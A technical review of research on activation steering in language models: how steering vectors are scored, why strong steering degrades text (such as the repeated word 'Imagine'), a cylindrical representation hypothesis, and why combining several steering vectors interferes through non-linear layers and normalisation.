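According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the benchmark uses a language model to give each answer three marks from 0 to 2: for fluency, for following the original instruction and for including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a method can't make up for ignoring the instruction by mentioning the concept often. For example, marks of 2, 0.5 and 2 give an overall score of 1.0, although their ordinary average is 1.5. The benchmark also uses each method's best steering strength for each concept.

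Raising the steering strength always reduced instruction following, for every method tested. At later layers, the concept became more prominent as the strength rose. At earlier layers, its prominence rose and then fell, so past some strength, steering harder reduces both prominence and instruction following.

Sparse autoencoders, which learn their directions without labels, were among the methods that ranked poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut that result in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to choose and name the directions, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to picking the wrong directions. But prompting had beaten fine-tuning on the same benchmark, so even matching fine-tuning would leave steering behind prompting.

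Prompting also beat steering in Xu's test of the analogy vector, which covered seven chat models from three families. Xu made the vector from 600 concepts, used 100 more to choose the layer, and tested the vector on another 300 with prompts that asked for a technical explanation. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on analogy quality, fluency and instruction following. The table gives the harmonic means of these scores for three of the seven models.

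| Model | Technical prompt | Technical prompt, steered | Prompt asking for an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.22 | 3.94 | 4.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.97 | 3.12 | 3.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.98 | 3.78 | 4.37 |

In the seven models, steering closed 18% to 58% of the gap between the two prompts. Random vectors of the same length left Gemma's score at about 3.22, so the gain came from the vector's direction.

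The grading model's scores probably understate the effect of steering on analogies. Fifteen people rated a sample of answers from three of the models for analogy quality, giving the technical answers an average of 1.32 and the steered ones 3.16. The grading model's scores for Gemma rose only from 2.74 to 3.53. Steering also raised Gemma's scores for fluency and following instructions. Technical explanations are hardly less fluent than analogies, and the prompts had asked for technical explanations, so a bias toward analogies may have raised all three scores. If so, the scores would hide mild damage to the text.

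Xu also tried the vector on base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. It did almost nothing in Gemma's base models, and Xu concludes that the direction exists in them but has no influence on the output. Extracting a vector doesn't show that the direction exists, since subtracting two averages always gives some vector. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because these base models scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for following instructions, so the harmonic mean can't exceed 2.4 however good the analogies are.

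The amount by which steering shifted the next-word probabilities is better evidence. This shift, measured as a KL divergence, was at most 0.018 in the 9B base model and 0.094 in its chat version. However, it was only 0.004 in the chat version of Qwen 2.5 32B, where steering did improve the analogies. Xu attributes this small shift to the model already using the direction. A small shift can therefore mean either that a model doesn't use a direction or that it already does.

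### The word "Imagine"

Steering can damage text in ways unrelated to the property. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review on the Alignment Forum, cites a study in which steering sometimes worsened answers to complex questions as much as halving the computation used to train the model would. Such figures seldom explain the damage, but Xu found its cause in the case of the analogy vector.

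The original vector worked well at a strength of 1. When the prompt called for a technical account of how two computers open a connection, Gemma's answer compared it to knocking on a door before starting a conversation. At a strength of 2, the answer began with "Imagine you want to" and then kept repeating "imagine". The word appeared 37 to 40 times, compared with 0 to 2 without steering, and the overall score fell from 3.0 to 1.4. Llama was less affected, with 4 occurrences.

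Analogies often begin with "Imagine", so the steering vector, which is the average difference between analogy prompts and technical prompts, included a push towards that word. Xu measured this push by projecting the steering vector onto the word's output vector, which the model uses to score "Imagine" as the next word. This component made up 10.3% of the steering vector's length in Gemma and 7.7% in Llama. Other words common in analogies, such as "think", "analogy" and "like", accounted for 2% to 6% each.

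The ten percent component is about eight times the average for a random direction, which in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B would have an average absolute cosine of only 0.013 with that output vector. The component also acts more directly than the rest of the vector, because it raises the word's score without needing later layers to process it.

The repetition probably arises because Xu added the vector at every token, which kept pushing the model towards "Imagine" after it had already written the word. A person who starts an analogy with "Imagine" has no reason to write it again in the next sentence, but an average over prompts can only capture that the word is likely, not that it is likely only once.

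Xu removed the component with the same kind of projection that face editing uses to keep a second attribute fixed, and the appendix extends this to the other words. The projection shortened the vector by only 1–5%. At a strength of 2, "Imagine" then appeared 3 to 6 times in Gemma's output, a 92% reduction. In Llama's output it fell from four occurrences to one, a 75% reduction, so most of the evidence comes from Gemma.

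At strengths of 0.5 to 1, the two vectors performed about equally well, so the word contributed little to the useful effect. At 3 and above, even the vector with the word projected out could make the model repeat other words, such as "Okay" and "picture". Removing words one at a time works only for those we know about, and adding a large enough vector in any direction may break the text.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, blame such damage on adding the same vector everywhere, whether or not the model is doing anything related to the property. They use the steering vector to change the model's weights instead. Take one component of the network, such as an attention head, that turns an input h into an output Wh. They change its weights by

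$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat{v}\, \hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|}$$

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The change in output is λ(k̂·h)v̂, and k̂·h is proportional to v·Wh, the amount that the component was already writing along v. The edit is therefore large on inputs for which the component was active in that direction and zero when it was not. Components that contribute little to the direction on average get a λ of zero and stay as they were. At equal performance on other tasks, the method beat the best steering baseline by 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning.

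### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

Gao and colleagues argue that the variation between inputs would remain even with better vectors. They still assume that each concept has a fixed direction, but drop the assumption that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, because superposition makes some directions overlap.

Take one input, and let r be the vector for the model's ordinary answer and r_c the vector for a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The difference between them is a sum over all the concepts that change:

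$$r_c - r = \sum_i \alpha_i\, a_i$$

where a_i is the direction of concept i and α_i is how much it changes. This difference is the central axis of the cylinder. The target concept's own direction usually lies at an angle to the axis. Its sideways part must cancel against the sideways parts of the other concepts, since the sum has none.

Suppose the axis of the ideal edit is (1, 0), the sum of (0.6, 0.8) from the target concept and (0.4, −0.8) from everything else. The steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.89 with this axis. But the first contains five times as much of the target concept, because its dot product with that concept's direction is 1.0, compared with 0.2 for the second.

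With more dimensions, the sideways part can point anywhere around the axis, which produces the cylinder. Gao and colleagues reduce the possibilities to a plane perpendicular to the axis. Some of its sectors help the concept appear and others delay it. A steering vector is the same for every input, but the axis and the sectors vary between inputs, so the vector can fall in a helpful sector for one question and an unhelpful one for the next.

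Three predictions follow. A larger sideways part should make both the concept appear and the text break down at a lower steering strength. The angle between the steering vector and the axis should predict, on average, how well steering works. Inputs with similar axes may respond differently, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis.

Gao and colleagues tested these predictions on 100 concepts from AxBench, at two layers each of Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. To test the first, they shrank the sideways part in 25 steps and tried 25 strengths at each. As predicted, concepts appeared later and the text stayed coherent for longer when the sideways part was smaller. But shrinking it also shortens the whole vector. A single input's axis is also noisy because it includes everything particular to that question, so the sideways part of an averaged steering vector may contain much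 of the true concept direction. A hypothesis with one ordinary direction per concept would then predict the same result. Replacing the sideways part with a random one of the same length would help distinguish the explanations.

For the second prediction, they derive that steerability should be proportional to

$$\sin^m\theta\, \cos^n\theta$$

where θ is the angle to the axis, and the exponents m and n are the same for all inputs. For each total m + n, they tried different splits and kept the highest correlation with the measured steerability. These correlations rose to a single peak, as the theory requires. The search over exponents leaves a lot of freedom, however. The formula also gives zero when the steering vector points exactly along the axis, whereas the hypothesis treats a push along the axis as the ideal edit.

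On the third prediction, the similarity between two inputs' axes had a correlation of −0.03 with the difference between the strengths at which the concept first appeared. That fits the hypothesis, but noise in measuring those strengths would also push the correlation towards zero.

They also mapped the cylinder directly. For a given input, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target sentence, found the main directions in which these vectors varied, and measured the model's error around them. In the example they show, the helpful and unhelpful sectors stayed in nearly the same place along the whole axis. This alignment is informative because the procedure doesn't force it. The existence of a dominant axis is less informative, because every optimisation started from a multiple of the same difference vector.

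The theory mainly adds to the single-direction picture an explanation of why steering can work well on average but fail on particular inputs. It doesn't yet help us avoid those failures because, according to the theory, the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to work out which sectors are helpful.

### Two or more vectors at once

If one vector makes an answer formal and another makes it short, adding both should make it formal and short. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) tested such combinations in Llama 2 7B with five properties: preferring quick rewards, seeking wealth, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and agreeing with the user's politics. Each vector came from 500 questions, each with two answers. Every vector except the one for agreeing with the user's politics had a clear effect when used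 alone.

They first merged the five vectors into one at layer 15. They tried eight versions, with the vectors summed or averaged, weighted or unweighted, and the result added or subtracted. Only the preference for quick rewards kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Some versions made the model give the same answer to more than 95% of the questions. Dilution may explain part of the failure, because averaging five vectors leaves each at a fifth of its strength, but it can't explain why some effects reversed.

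Adding the five vectors at five layers, 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on quick rewards and wealth were about as large as when each vector was used alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable, and at low strengths agreeableness shifted in the opposite direction from the one intended. At a strength of 1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next word of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

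*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, with requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, in 10 to 50 words, or in lower case. An answer counts only if it meets all the requirements. The table shows results for pairs of requirements in Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Both met, first set of pairs | Both met, second set of pairs | Quality of successful answers (1–5) |
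|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.1 |
| Merged LoRA fine-tuning | 81.5% | 44.8% | 4.7 |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 4.9 |
| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 4.9 |

The second set includes requirements that the steering tokens were not trained on. It is also harder for other reasons. For example, title case conflicts with German, which capitalises every noun.

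Summed vectors failed almost completely, and the few answers that met both requirements were barely coherent. Combining the vectors was not the only cause, since Radevski and colleagues note that single steering vectors also do much worse than instructions on requirements like these. A vector that shortens answers cannot make the model stop at 50 words, and the low quality suggests that the steering strength was too high for the model to write properly.

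Steering tokens are trained vectors that go into the prompt as if they were words. When two of them were placed side by side, the output met both requirements in 62.1% of cases in the second set, and adding a trained token meaning "and" between them raised this to 76.9%. Here the model's layers combine the two requirements, so the combination doesn't have to be a sum.

Kang and colleagues returned to plain addition but added each vector at the layer and strength that worked best for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. They tested four models on 70 English questions and took the harmonic mean of three scores: whether the answer was in the target language, how much shorter it was than the unsteered answer, and whether it was relevant.

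The combination worked for many languages, best in Qwen 2.5 14B and worst in Llama 3.1 8B, but it generally scored below a prompt that asked for a brief answer in the language. The scores can also miss problems in an answer. When asked how vaccination protects people and what herd immunity is, a steered model gave a short reply in German. The reply was presented as a success, but it contained grammatical mistakes and left out herd immunity.

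Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine better when they are closer to perpendicular. In their models, the cosine between the language and conciseness vectors was near zero, though slightly positive at late layers. The suggestion is plausible, but it rests on very few combinations, and they added these two vectors at early and middle layers, where the overlap was smallest. A positive cosine should not by itself weaken either edit. If two vectors of length 1 have a positive cosine c, adding both moves the embedding by 1 + c along each, compared with 1 when that vector is added alone.

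When several vectors are added at once, their combined length may matter more than the angles between them. If the text breaks down once the sum is longer than some length R, a single vector can have length R, but two perpendicular vectors of equal length can each have only R/√2, or 71% of R, and five can each have only 45%. Each effect then has to be weaker, even if the vectors do not interfere with each other.

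### How harmless edits interfere

Addition itself never causes interference, since h + a + b contains both edits in full. The trouble comes from what the later layers do with the sum. Let F be the part of the network from the edited layer to the output. The combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by

$$F(h+a+b) - F(h+a) - F(h+b) + F(h)$$

This has the same form as the interaction between colour and object in caption embeddings, and it is zero if F is linear. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a linear approximation of F that holds near the starting point, so the effects of small edits approximately add. But steering has to be strong enough to change the text, and at that strength the attention, normalisation and other non-linear steps between the edited layer and the output start to matter.

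Two steering vectors can together cause a side effect that neither causes alone. Suppose a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and its input is currently −3. The formality vector and the brevity vector each raise the input by 2. Either vector alone leaves the input at −1 and the output at zero, so testing them separately reveals no side effect. Adding both raises the input to 1, and the neuron becomes active. If that neuron makes the model more likely to repeat a word, only the combined edit will have this effect.

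Normalisation makes two edits interfere even when their vectors are perpendicular. Language models typically rescale the embedding to a standard length before a layer processes it. Suppose the original embedding and the two edits are mutually perpendicular and each has length 10. With one edit, the total length is 14.1, so rescaling to length 1 shrinks the edit to 0.71. With both, the total length is 17.3, and each edit shrinks to 0.58. The second edit therefore cuts the effect of the first by 18%. It also shrinks the original embedding by 18%, which leaves the model with a weaker record of what the user asked.

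Adding the vectors at different layers doesn't avoid these effects. As van der Weij and colleagues point out, a vector added at layer 11 goes into embeddings that an edit at layer 10 has already changed, and the layer 11 edit also changes the effect of the earlier one. Both vectors remain in the residual stream, so the total change to the embeddings still grows. Separate layers may have worked better in their experiment because each vector acted at a suitable depth, or because the strengths were different. Comparing the two arrangements at equal total vector length would help distinguish these explanations.

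The effects of two vectors add exactly only after the last layer, where the log odds between two words depend on a single dot product. But late layers can be poor places to steer. Kang and colleagues found that language vectors scored close to zero at the latest layer they tried, in every model and at every strength.
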